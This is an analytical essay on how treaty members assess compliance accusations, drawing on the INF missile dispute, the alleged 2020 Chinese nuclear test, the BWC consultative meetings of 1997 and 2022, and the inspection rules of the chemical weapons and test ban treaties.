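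The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said in February 2026 that it left because Russian violations put it at an "intolerable disadvantage", according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). He added that American missiles of the formerly banned ranges were close to deployment. President Trump had complained in 2018 that China, which was not a party, could build such missiles freely. The United States therefore had a second reason to leave, but the violation was still real.

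Russia made counter-charges about American target missiles, armed drones and the Mk 41 launchers at a missile defence site in Romania. The complaint about the launchers had some technical basis, because American warships use the Mk 41 to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly much farther than 500 kilometres. The United States replied that the Romanian site held only defensive interceptors and lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks.

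The United States fired a cruise missile from a Mk 41 launcher on land on 18 August 2019, sixteen days after it left the treaty. The Pentagon said the system differed from the one in Romania. The test showed that the basic hardware could launch cruise missiles from land, as Russia feared, but not that anyone had equipped the Romanian site to do so.

Russia probably pressed the point partly to distract from its own missile, but the question was fair, and a visit could have largely answered it. In January 2022 the United States offered to discuss a way for Russia to confirm that the sites in Romania and Poland held no Tomahawks. A treaty body that dismissed the counter-charge because of Russia's motive would have missed a problem it could solve.

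### The alleged Chinese nuclear test

DiNanno also made a new charge in his statement of 6 February 2026 to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. He said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and that the Chinese army had hidden them by decoupling, which means setting off a device inside a large underground cavity to muffle the shock.

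According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

The public evidence is a very small tremor. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from Lop Nur, China's main test site, about 450 miles away. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion", as Brumfiel reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

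Robert Floyd heads the CTBTO, the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network. In a CTBTO statement of 6 February 2026, he said that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. In a second statement, on 17 February, he said that it had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". The two statements are compatible because the network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far weaker. Floyd said that nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone. The coordinates he gave are roughly 60 kilometres apart, though the location of such weak events is uncertain. Anyone who claims there was a single explosion will have to explain the other signal.

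The Norwegian monitoring foundation NORSAR found a signal in the same minute. The signal was consistent with an explosion, but a natural earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told Brumfiel that a nuclear explosion of that magnitude would have equaled perhaps tens of tons of TNT, or much more if a cavity had muffled it.

New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* reports that Yeaw spoke of about 10 tons. A 2012 study by the US National Academies, which Liang cites, estimated that decoupling in rock reduces the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. A signal that looks like 10 tons could therefore come from a test of 200 to 400 tons, which is still below the network's threshold.

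Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's data for 21 to 23 June by comparing weak signals with those of known events. He found 30 events in the region, 20 of them between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggests mining and other industry. He did not identify a test, and he notes that an analyst would still have to review the automatic results. He adds that gases from an explosion in hard rock can escape through cracks and reveal a test that seismometers miss. DiNanno did not mention any such gases in his statement.

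Satellite images have not helped either. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive for or against the charge. It mentions a magnitude 4.1 event on the same day, but the earthquake was about 200 kilometres from the site and probably unrelated.

China has claimed more than the evidence supports. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said on 11 February that the first CTBTO statement "fully demonstrates" that the charge is groundless (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). But a network with a detection threshold of 500 tonnes cannot rule out a smaller test. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, observe that China has not commented on the two seismic events. An innocent state could have explained them, but it might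 also prefer not to discuss a military site.

Chinese officials also accuse the United States of "fabricating a pretext for resuming nuclear testing", according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). They can point to the timing, because DiNanno spoke the day after the expiry of New START, the treaty that had limited American and Russian nuclear forces. He made the allegation while explaining Trump's order to resume American testing "on an equal basis". According to TWZ, the State Department's April 2025 compliance report mentioned no such Chinese test.

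Other facts suggest that the suspicion came before the order. In August 2019 the State Department wrote that China had probably carried out several "nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018, though it did not call them a violation. A former senior official told CNN, in a report that KRDO carried, that the government had declassified its information about the 2020 test.

PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, traces the assessment to the Biden administration. It infers that the assessment is held with high confidence because members of Congress with access to the intelligence have not disputed it. This is weak evidence, since those members could hardly voice doubts about secret intelligence in public. If the assessment is that old, the administration that published it chose the timing but did not invent it for the occasion.

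Yeaw's later conduct is mixed. On 23 February he called the event a "probable explosion", a more cautious description than he had given six days earlier. He acknowledged that some countries might not trust American assessments and said he believed "more will be coming". Newsday reported that he met a Chinese delegation the next day, according to the State Department. But he would not tell NPR whether the United States had any evidence beyond the seismic readings.

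On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the experiment imitated a decoupled test. A government that really suspected a violation would probably do such work, but the United States would want the capability anyway.

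An on-site inspection could provide much better evidence, but the treaty's inspection and clarification procedures are not available until it enters into force. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that the time that has passed since 2020 also makes the question harder to answer. They add that the United States is not pursuing ratification and was the only country to vote against a UN resolution on the treaty in 2025. A government that wanted inspections might be expected to support the treaty, but China has not ratified it either. The public record neither proves the charge nor shows that it was made in bad faith. In his first account, Yeaw expressed more certainty than the public data justify, and only evidence he has not released could support that certainty.

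### Which tests misfire

In the table, "yes" means that the warning sign was present.

| Warning sign | Korea, 1952 | Yellow rain, 1981 | Iraq, 2003 | 9M729 missile | Mk 41 launcher | Chinese test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuser avoids questions or access | Yes | No | Partly; war ended inspections | Partly; skipped a display | No | Partly; withholds any other evidence |
| Charge shifts when answered | Yes; incidents multiplied | Yes; pollen became an ingredient | Yes; from weapons to intentions, after the war | No | No | No; wording grew more cautious |
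| Verdict came before the reply | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; private talks came first | Unclear | Unclear |
| No finding would refute it | Yes | Partly | Largely | No | No | Unclear; no inspection is available |
| No independent support | Yes | Partly | Largely | No, after 2018 | No | Partly; others detected a tremor |
| Timing serves another aim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Likely nature of the charge | False, and invented at least in part | Mistaken | False; sincerity disputed | True | Fair question, mixed motive | Unproven |

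Convenient timing is the least useful sign, because invented, mistaken and true charges can all have it. Governments seldom publish an accusation, even a true one, unless it serves some purpose.

An early verdict is not a much better way to tell invented charges from mistaken or true ones. A government usually makes up its mind before it accuses a rival in public, and any private consultation may stay secret for years. An early verdict is stronger evidence when a meeting is meant to hear the reply and the accuser tries to settle the outcome in advance, which is why Russia's early draft of the 2022 outcome deserves attention.

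An accuser's willingness to have its charge checked can be a misleading sign of whether the charge is honest. The United States had a good reason to skip the Russian missile display, and an intelligence service may have to withhold evidence to protect its source. An accuser can also demand an inquiry that it knows it will not get, as Russia did at the Security Council in 2022.

The refutation test is unfair to an accuser whose rival is hiding something. Anyone who insisted in 1993 that Iraq had a secret biological weapons programme would have been right, but would have sounded unreasonable because two years of inspections had not exposed one. It is better to ask the accuser, before any inspection, which site, record or sample would satisfy it. A sincere accuser can usually name something, even if the accused then refuses to provide it.

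Independent support for a charge is a poor guide to the accuser's sincerity, and it is easy to misjudge. The American charge about the 9M729 was probably true, although for years it rested on one government's secret intelligence. A commission of foreign scientists backed the Korean charge, which was almost certainly false. The value of outside support depends on whether the outsiders collected their own evidence or worked from what the accuser gave them.

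A charge that changes under questioning is a stronger sign of invention, provided that the assessor doesn't count added detail as a change. American officials added detail about the 9M729 missile and the Chinese tremor without changing either accusation. But this test would have wrongly flagged the yellow rain charge as invented, because people who sincerely believe a charge also revise it to explain away evidence against it.

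## Hearing the charge among the treaty's members

A treaty member that suspects a charge is invented still has good reason to hear it. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2022), a non-governmental organisation that reports on BWC meetings, wrote in April 2022 that experienced analysts had found no support for Russia's allegations in the material Russia had published. It still wanted members to examine the charge carefully, because untested allegations use up working time and raise doubts about whether the treaty could handle a real breach.

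### How a consultative meeting works

In Article V of the BWC, members "undertake to consult one another and to cooperate" in solving problems with the treaty's aims or application, which they may also do through "appropriate international procedures" of the United Nations. According to Zanders, the negotiators took some of this wording from the 1971 Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor. They left out its verification provisions. Article V therefore obliges an accused state to discuss a concern but not to let anyone into its laboratories.

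The members worked out the procedure later, at their review conferences of 1980, 1986 and 1991. A state that wants a formal consultative meeting applies to one of the three depositaries, Russia, Britain and the United States. The depositaries must tell all members immediately, hold an informal meeting on the arrangements within 30 days, and open the formal meeting within 60 days of receiving the request. The accuser may talk to the accused first but doesn't have to. Members have agreed that any allegation of a breach deserves a "specific and timely response" from the state concerned. Members at the meeting can ask for specialist help through the United Nations.

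Jozef Goldblat, an expert in international law, saw a basic weakness in this arrangement in 1972. He wrote that direct consultation is "redundant when a problem arises between friendly nations" and "inoperative" when the states concerned are at war or will not cooperate for some other reason. Hostile states have little reason to accept each other's answers. Goldblat also doubted that other UN bodies could do much without a specific mandate.

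By 2025 the members had held only two formal consultative meetings, so there is little experience to test his objection against. Cuba and the United States were hostile but at peace when they met in 1997, while in 2022 Russia was at war with one of the two states it accused.

### Cuba and the insects

On 21 October 1996 an American aircraft built to spray drug crops flew over Cuba, with permission, on its way from Florida to Grand Cayman. On 18 December Cuban authorities found the first signs of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, in Matanzas province. The Cuban government soon alleged that the aircraft had released the insects.

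On 26 December 1996, Cuba's foreign ministry sent a note to the American mission in Havana asking what the aircraft had been doing. The United States replied on 2 February 1997 that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner below him and had marked his position with smoke. Cuba did not accept this. It informed the UN Secretary-General, asked the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization for help against the infestation, and took the charge to the UN Disarmament Commission, which did nothing. In May the State Department called the charge "deliberate disinformation". On 30 June Cuba asked Russia, as a depositary, to call a formal meeting. Zanders's *Treaties are like roses* (CBRNe World, 2022) reconstructs these steps from official documents.

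Some governments doubted that the BWC covered insects. A British draft of 1969 had mentioned "infestation", but the final treaty does not. The doubters, including the United States, agreed to hear Cuba without settling the question because, as the American delegation put it, the meeting was "not a gathering to define the convention".

About 80 members met privately in Geneva from 25 to 27 August, in a meeting chaired by the British ambassador Ian Soutar. Cuba and the United States seem to have had only the first day to argue their cases. Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate its suspicions. The United States objected that it had already explained the flight, and the meeting did not pursue the request.

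Experts could have tested some of the evidence. Zanders points out that Cuba did not challenge the United States to show that the aircraft's equipment could not release insects or their eggs. The United States did not ask for an independent genetic analysis, which might have shown where the insects came from. The argument remained about whether the flight had caused an outbreak that Cuba discovered eight weeks later.

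The members disagreed even about whether they had finished consulting. According to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties to the Convention* (1997), some thought there had not been enough time to resolve everything, while others thought that holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult. The members agreed to accept written observations, including from technical experts, until 27 September, and asked Soutar to report by the end of the year.

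Twelve states sent observations. On 15 December Soutar wrote to all members that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", partly because the subject was technically complex and time had passed. Cuba and the United States then let the matter rest. Goldblat had been right that consultation would not settle the facts between hostile states, but it did help to contain the quarrel, though this depended on Cuba's willingness to stop.

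### Russia's questions in 2022

Russia requested its meeting on 29 June 2022, a day after it refused to send Washington legible copies of its documents. It said it had received no replies in bilateral consultations and asked the members to meet from 18 to 22 July, according to The Trench's *Maintaining treaty integrity in the face of biological disinformation warfare* (2022). The members instead held the informal meeting on 27 July and opened the formal one with a brief procedural session on 26 August, two days before the 60-day deadline. The hearing took place from 5 to 9 September, and 89 members attended.

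Russia spoke first. Ukraine and the United States replied with a series of presentations over two days. They defended the American funding as peaceful cooperation under Article X, which had once benefited Russia too.

One set of questions concerned three American patents for technology related to turning toxins into weapons. The United States answered that a patent lets its owner stop others from making an invention but does not give the owner permission to make it. It added that other countries, including Russia, had issued similar patents, and suggested that members discuss how best to handle such applications (Quinn, 2022, *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges*). The reply was sensible, and the question was fair because such patents could worry even a member with no hostile purpose.

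Russia pointed to 422 "storage units" of cholera and 32 of anthrax at an institute in Ukraine, and argued that a country without mass outbreaks did not need them. The British ambassador, Liddle (2022), replied in *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Article 5 Formal Consultative Meeting, September 2022* that "storage unit" was an ambiguous term. He also cited 32 recorded incidents of anthrax in Ukraine between 1997 and 2022 and a cholera epidemic in 1994 and 1995. Laboratories keep strains from past outbreaks to study the next ones, so the collections were consistent with peaceful research.

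Russia also alleged that drones found in Ukraine could spray biological agents. Its evidence was a letter about export controls from Baykar, a Turkish drone maker. According to Liddle, Baykar had written in that letter that its drones could not carry the spraying equipment Russia described. The drones in Russia's documents appeared to be Chinese agricultural models.

Konstantin Vorontsov, the head of Russia's delegation, told the closing session that "the overwhelming majority" of Russia's claims had gone unanswered. Russia and seven other states made a milder statement, published by the Russian foreign ministry as the *Joint Statement on the Results of the Consultative meeting* (2022). They thanked the chair but regretted that they had not received "exhaustive explanations". They called on members to use every available procedure, including a complaint to the Security Council.

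Some of Russia's questions may well have gone unanswered, because Russia kept adding to them. Zanders found that Ukraine and the United States addressed the concerns Russia had sent them beforehand, while the Russian delegation raised new ones during the meeting. Russia's written submissions ranged from the purpose of the laboratories to the general state of public health in Ukraine. In one paper, published by the United Nations (2022), Russia said its evidence included more than two thousand pages.

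On the first day of the hearing, Russia's delegation was also already showing selected countries a draft joint statement about the outcome. *Right of Reply* (Ward, 2022) reports that the draft concluded that Ukraine and the United States had failed to answer, although they had not yet begun their presentation. Zanders also reports that the draft was circulating that day, and that it deplored the outcome. Neither man is a neutral witness, since Ward led the American delegation and Zanders has advised the EU's delegations. Delegations often prepare texts in advance, and Russia could argue that it was describing the failure to answer its June note. But a government that wanted to hear the answers would have waited for them before drafting a conclusion.

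### How the members lined up

Because many delegations published their statements, Lentzos could count positions from the working papers and related documents:

| Position | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Alleged that the United States and Ukraine had broken the treaty | 1 (Russia) |
| Backed Russia's use of the procedure and saw questions left to answer | 8 |
| Rejected the charge, apart from the two accused | 42 |
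| Took neither side | 12 |
| Attended but published no view | 25 |

The eight were Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. China went furthest and added questions of its own, but even it did not formally allege a violation. Iran supported only Russia's right to call the meeting and asked the United States to clarify matters openly. It did not sign the joint statement.

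Thirty-five of the 42 rejections came through a single statement that the Czech Republic made for the European Union and countries that aligned themselves with it. Press reports often gave the count as 35 to 7, comparing the countries behind that statement with Russia's seven co-sponsors. That count overstates Russia's support, because none of the seven endorsed the charge itself, and omits countries that rejected the charge separately. Canada, for example, said it had been the target of a similar campaign in 2011 over a joint project with Kyrgyzstan (Global Affairs Canada, 2022).

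The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) also lists 42 members that gave national statements, but they are a different group. They included Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Venezuela, while many of the countries behind the EU statement did not speak separately.

Lentzos's count also includes some states that may not have attended. The advance version of the final report does not list Zimbabwe or the EU members Croatia and Greece as participants, so her figure of 25 silent states may be slightly too low.

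Russia was isolated, but the states that rejected its charge were not a majority. Including Ukraine and the United States, they numbered 44, just under half of the 90 states that attended. The 90 include Syria, which had signed the treaty but not joined it. More than half of the treaty's members did not attend. Some of the silent states may have doubted the charge but not wanted to offend Russia, and others may not have cared.

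Some later accounts made the result sound more decisive than it was. In a State Department press statement, *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Price (2022) announced that the American delegation had "dispelled" Russia's allegations. Non-governmental organisations told the members in a *Joint NGO statement* that the meeting had discussed and rejected the allegations. Most delegations that took a side rejected the charge, but the meeting as a body made no such finding.

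### Why a dispute ends without a finding

The 2022 report gives the result in one sentence, which begins "No consensus was reached". Under the consensus rule, a decision needs the agreement of every participating member, including the accuser and the accused. The other members therefore could not clear the United States without Russia's agreement or find it in breach without American agreement.

Under the consensus rule, Goldblat's problem also arises in the meeting. Two enemies who cannot settle a dispute alone might accept the judgement of 80 other states, but those states cannot give one unless both enemies agree to it. Zanders concludes that more time and better technical advice would have made no difference in 1997, because Cuba and the United States would still have had to agree on the result.

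A guilty state can use its veto as easily as an innocent one, so a lack of consensus is not evidence about whether a violation occurred. An accuser can still exploit it by claiming that its questions were never answered. In November 2022 the United States declared the consultation "completed and closed", but in August 2023 Russia told a working group of members that its questions remained pending because the meeting had not reached consensus. Each could claim that the report allowed its reading.

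The members had one possible way around the veto. In 2022 they adopted the rules of procedure from their 2016 review conference, which allow a decision by special majority if members still cannot reach consensus 48 hours after someone requests a vote. Neither meeting's report mentions such a vote. In 2022 the result would probably have depended on the neutral and silent states, which would have had to choose sides in public. It would have reflected alliances as well as evidence, since so many rejections came from one bloc. Members who want to judge a charge on its merits have reason to be wary of such a verdict, even when they expect to win.

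### Choices that affect a hearing

Both times, the members chose a chair from the country that had presided over the previous review conference, Britain in 1997 and Hungary in 2022. Neither country was neutral in the ordinary sense. Britain was a close American ally, and Hungary belonged to the European Union, whose statement rejected Russia's charge. But because the members followed precedent, nobody had picked the chair to suit the dispute, and Russia and its co-sponsors later thanked the Hungarian chair, György Molnár. The members would be wise to make this practice a rule before the next dispute. Zanders expects that the non-aligned countries, the largest of the treaty's regional groups, may claim the chair next time.

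A chair also needs the authority to keep order. Under the rules adopted in 2022, Molnár could intervene when a speaker strayed from the subject, and the meeting could limit speaking time. One senior diplomat still told Zanders that the proceedings were "ugly" and that Russia repeatedly interrupted others, especially when they mentioned the war. Russia had linked the laboratories to the war when it justified the invasion, so a strict ruling on whether the war was relevant would have been hard to defend either way.

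The deadlines for convening a meeting worked in both cases, but the time allowed for answers caused trouble. In 1997 the United States took 38 days to answer Cuba's first note, which concerned a single flight. In 2022 Russia gave it ten days to answer a note with many documents attached. If Russia had sent legible copies on 28 June instead of refusing, the 30 days that the United States wanted would have ended on 28 July, well before the meeting opened. The reply period should therefore start when the accused receives readable documents, and the accuser should have to wait until it ends before calling a meeting, unless there is an urgent danger.

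Physical evidence needs a shorter deadline than documents do. The members did not discuss Cuba's insects until eight months after their discovery. Samples taken early and kept securely would have helped Soutar more than the extra months he gained for written observations.

Cuba alleged one release of one insect from one aircraft, so the United States could answer the whole charge, however unconvincing Cuba found the answer. Russia's charge was much harder to answer in full because it covered laboratories, patents, drones and public health, and it grew during the hearing. The accuser should submit a numbered list of questions before the meeting, and the chair should record the accused's answer to each. The rules should allow follow-up questions that arise from those answers, because a truthful answer may expose a new problem and a real violator would welcome a ban on them. A new allegation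 about a different place or activity should wait for its own hearing.

Both meetings were private, but in 2022 delegations could publish their papers on the UN's website, which collected more than 70. From the 1997 meeting, only the report and Soutar's follow-up letter are officially available. The lack of public records left room for error. On 28 August, a day after the 1997 meeting closed, Farmers Weekly's *UN dismisses Cubas bio-warfare claims* (1997) wrongly reported that the claims had been dismissed, though it also noted that Soutar would report in December.

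Publication has a drawback, because Russia's allegations now circulate as numbered UN documents, which a casual reader may mistake for UN findings. But the replies circulate in the same form, and without the papers no outsider could have shown how few states endorsed the charge. A summary record of what delegations said aloud would also have shown which questions Russia added during the meeting and whether anyone answered them, but the members kept none. Even with such a record, a delegation that needs to discuss a secret could ask to do so in closed session.

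Soutar's letter may be the most useful precedent from 1997. He consulted the vice-chairs, who came from six countries including Russia, and then reported in his own name, attaching the twelve states' observations and the replies from Cuba and the United States. In 2022 the members provided only for a joint report, whose wording Russia and the United States both had to accept. Neither country could have vetoed a chair's report, though either could have called it biased. Such a report could have set out which documents were authentic, which questions the accused had answered and what the accuser still disputed, without ruling on guilt.

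## Deciding whether a charge deserves an investigation

Six weeks after the September 2022 meeting ended without a finding, Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate its charge. The Council had to decide whether an investigation was worthwhile before anyone could know what it would find. BWC members rely on a political vote in the Security Council for this decision. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless members stop it, while under the nuclear test ban treaty, which is not in force, an inspection would need members' approval. The chemical weapons and test ban treaties also have an abuse filter, a rule that lets members stop or penalise a frivolous or abusive request.

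### Russia's complaint under Article VI

Article VI of the BWC lets a member that "finds" another in breach complain to the UN Security Council. The complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity", and every member promises to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Zanders points out that the accuser has to be certain of the breach, while the Council only "may" act. Read literally, Article VI excludes a government with a serious but unproven suspicion, even though such a government most needs an investigation.

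BWC negotiators also drafted a resolution committing the Council to act on complaints without a veto, but dropped it. Members never agreed who would investigate or how. On 27 October 2022, Adedeji Ebo, the UN's deputy disarmament chief, told the Council that the treaty gave no guidance on the type of investigation, according to UN News' *UN still sees no sign of biological weapons in Ukraine*.

With its complaint of 24 October, Russia sent a draft resolution that would have set up a commission of all 15 Security Council members (United Nations, *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint*, 2022). The commission would have included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. It was to report by 30 November, two days after the treaty's review conference opened. Quinn (2022) notes in *Russia Loses Bid for UN Probe of Ukraine, United States* that the draft did not explain how the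 commission would work.

Some Council members asked for a precise mandate because the first investigation under Article VI would set a precedent. Russia held two rounds of negotiations and then put its draft to a vote unchanged, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). The BWC gives an accuser no right to choose the investigators or their deadline, and Russia could propose both only because it sits on the Council.

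The commission would have had 28 days to agree on its methods, examine a file of more than 300 pages and write a report. It would also have struggled to collect its own evidence. Zanders notes that a UN team cannot enter Ukrainian territory, including the occupied parts, without Kyiv's permission. Nobody could have guaranteed that Russia had left the captured laboratories and their papers as it found them. If the commission had stayed in New York, it would mostly have reread documents and replies that its members had already seen.

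### Why ten members abstained

On 2 November China and Russia voted for the draft, and Britain, France and the United States voted against it. The ten elected members of the Council all abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so an abstention hurt Russia as much as a "no". Zanders reports that the ten had agreed beforehand to abstain together so as not to appear divided. The UN Security Council's record of the meeting shows that they had different reasons:

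| Member | Reason for abstaining | Accused Russia of misusing the procedure? |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | Russia had not substantiated its claims | Yes |
| Brazil | The conditions for an investigation were not met "at the moment" | No |
| Gabon | Gave none that day | No |
| Ghana | No "compelling prima facie case", and no consensus in September | No |
| India | The countries concerned should consult and cooperate | No |
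| Ireland | No credible evidence; an investigation would be neither justifiable nor useful | Yes |
| Kenya | Investigators must have the confidence of all parties | No |
| Mexico | No credible evidence, an unrealistic deadline, and Russia as judge in its own case | No |
| Norway | No "probable cause", and a bad precedent for honest complaints | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | No broad agreement on how Article VI should work | No |

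The ten countries that abstained did not all mean to clear the United States and Ukraine. Gabon had called for an independent inquiry on 27 October, according to Security Council Report, and Ghana said that only further assessment by the relevant institutions could settle the question of Ukraine's programmes.

Mexico, Norway and Ghana each named a different standard of evidence. "Credible evidence" can mean little more than evidence worth taking seriously. "Probable cause", a term from American criminal law, means reasonable grounds to think that an offence occurred. A "prima facie case" is one strong enough to succeed if nobody answers it. The BWC contains none of these standards, and none of the three delegations explained how much evidence its standard would require.

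A high standard of evidence is a problem because an accuser often needs an investigation to get good evidence. How much evidence members should demand depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that missing a violation is ten times as bad as investigating an innocent state, and that investigators always find violations. Members should then investigate whenever they think the chance of a violation is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. If investigators would find a violation only half the time, an investigation is less useful and the threshold rises to one in six. Mexico's objections to the evidence and to the commission therefore strengthened each other.

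China said it voted for the draft because the September meeting had not fully answered Russia's questions. It called the complaint "reasonable and legitimate" and said that a fair investigation could settle concerns about compliance. As in September, it did not endorse the charge. In The Trench's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*, Zanders speculates that China may have had another motive, because the precedent would have given it a permanent seat on any later commission, including one investigating China. A fair investigation may well benefit an innocent state, but if unanswered questions are enough to start one, an accuser can always get an investigation by asking more questions than anyone can answer.

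### Using the same evidence twice

Russia's complaint relied on material that it had already shown to the UN Security Council in the spring and to treaty members in September. According to Zanders, several elected members of the Council explained after the vote that an accuser cannot simply reuse evidence that failed to convince another body. The Council's record of that day partly supports this account, though no elected member stated a general rule. Norway noted that the September meeting had already dealt with the same accusations, and Ireland found no credible evidence in what Russia had submitted to either body. France, a permanent member, said that Russia had admitted having nothing new.

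In The Trench, Zanders proposes that BWC members bar accusers from basing an Article VI complaint on evidence that another formal consultative body has found inconclusive or insufficient. This would save a lot of work, but it could also protect a guilty state, which could block any finding at a consultative meeting and then argue that the evidence had been inconclusive. Honest accusers might skip consultation, which the BWC does not require before a complaint, and save their evidence for the UN Security Council.

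A fairer rule would let an accuser reuse a document after explaining what was wrong with the accused's reply. For example, Russia could have explained why the history of cholera in Ukraine did not account for the samples in the Ukrainian institute. Instead, according to the United Nations summary of the 27 October meeting, Russia repeated that Ukraine had no mass outbreaks to justify the collection.

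### Whether three "no" votes were a veto

The Security Council can act on procedural matters with nine votes, but on everything else each permanent member also has a veto. If the decision to open an Article VI investigation is procedural, nine members could investigate the United States, Russia or China against its will. If it isn't, any permanent member can veto an investigation of itself or its friends.

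Zanders argues in The Trench that the vote of 2 November was procedural. Ghana's ambassador, who was presiding, announced that the draft had failed "to obtain the required number of votes". When a veto defeats a draft, the president normally attributes the defeat to a permanent member's negative vote. Zanders adds that the draft only created a commission and chose its members, which is typical procedural business, and that Russia had asked the Council to consider the draft, not the complaint.

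The president's wording is little evidence of whether the vote was procedural. According to Security Council Report, a permanent member's "no" counts as a veto only if the draft has at least nine votes in favour. This draft had two, so the president would have announced the result the same way in either case.

The argument about the commission is better, but the precedents conflict. In 1948 a Soviet veto stopped the Council from setting up a subcommittee on the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. In 1959 the Council created one on Laos, although the Soviet Union voted against it, after the Council's president ruled that the vote was procedural. Diplomats disagreed again in 2022. Representatives of several elected members told Zanders that the vote was procedural, while the lawyers of at least one permanent member thought it was not. The next permanent member to face an Article VI complaint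 will probably claim a veto.

The UN Charter also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but the Security Council has rarely enforced this rule. Russia, the accuser, and the United States, one of the accused, both voted on 2 November.

### Chemical weapons: inspect unless members object

*Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory. Members should first try to settle their doubts by consultation "whenever possible", but this does not limit their right to request an inspection.

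The accuser sends its request at the same time to the Director-General, who heads the treaty's organisation, and to the Executive Council. The Director-General checks that the request identifies the site, the treaty provision at issue and the information behind the suspicion. The Executive Council has 41 elected members, according to FDD (2021), an American think tank. It can stop the inspection within 12 hours if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. Stopping it requires the votes of three quarters of all members, or 31, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

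A delegation that abstains, or that cannot get instructions from its capital overnight, therefore helps the inspection go ahead. The Executive Council's discussions must not delay the inspectors. The treaty's Verification Annex, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, requires the Director-General to send a team "as soon as possible" after receiving a request. Speed matters because a violator might need only a few days to clean its equipment or move its chemicals.

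Once it has the inspectors' report, the Executive Council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If so, the Council also examines whether the accuser should pay some of the costs. A report that found no violation would not be enough to show abuse.

### Nuclear tests: inspect only if members approve

Article IV of the test ban treaty requires a member to base any request for an inspection on data from the treaty's monitoring network, technical information from its own satellites and sensors, or both. The accused has up to 72 hours to answer a request for clarification, and the treaty's Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the inspection request. At least 30 of the Council's 51 members must vote in favour, so 22 members can block an inspection by voting against it, abstaining or staying away.

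Waiting four days does less harm here than in a chemical weapons case, because an underground explosion leaves aftershocks and radioactive gases that inspectors may still detect weeks later. The inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days, after which a majority of the Executive Council can end the inspection.

If the Executive Council rejects an inspection request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it can make the accuser pay for the preparations, suspend the accuser's right to request inspections for a time, and suspend its right to serve on the Council.

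A suspension would matter more to a large state than a bill. But if members refuse a request, they have to decide on penalties before anyone has visited the site. A state with a real suspicion and few allies might stay silent rather than risk losing its right to ask again. The chemical weapons rule is fairer in this respect, because members consider penalties only after seeing the inspectors' report.

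| | BWC, Article VI | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| If members do nothing | No investigation | Inspection | No inspection |
| Votes that decide | 9 of 15 to start; a veto may apply | 31 of 41 to stop | 30 of 51 to start |
| Time limit | None | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Accuser and accused may vote | Yes, if on the Council | No | Yes, if on its Executive Council |
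| Penalty for abuse | None | Some or all of the costs | Costs of preparation; suspension of rights |

### The 2022 complaint under each rule

The positions that governments took in autumn 2022 give a rough idea of how they would have voted if the BWC had had inspectors and used one of these filters to decide whether to send them. Governments might have chosen differently, though, with a real inspection at stake.

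Under the chemical weapons rule, Russia would first have had to name a site, and this requirement alone would have narrowed its sprawling charge to one that somebody could check. Russia could have named the institute in Odesa that held cholera and anthrax strains and asked inspectors to look for signs of weapons production. The American patents would no longer have been part of the case, because they gave inspectors no site to visit.

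If the Security Council had applied the three-quarters rule to its 15 members, it would probably have failed to stop the inspection. It would have needed 12 votes, and Russia and the United States could not have taken part, so every other member except China would have had to call the request frivolous or abusive. Only five of those 12 accused Russia of misusing the procedure: Britain, France, Albania, Ireland and Norway.

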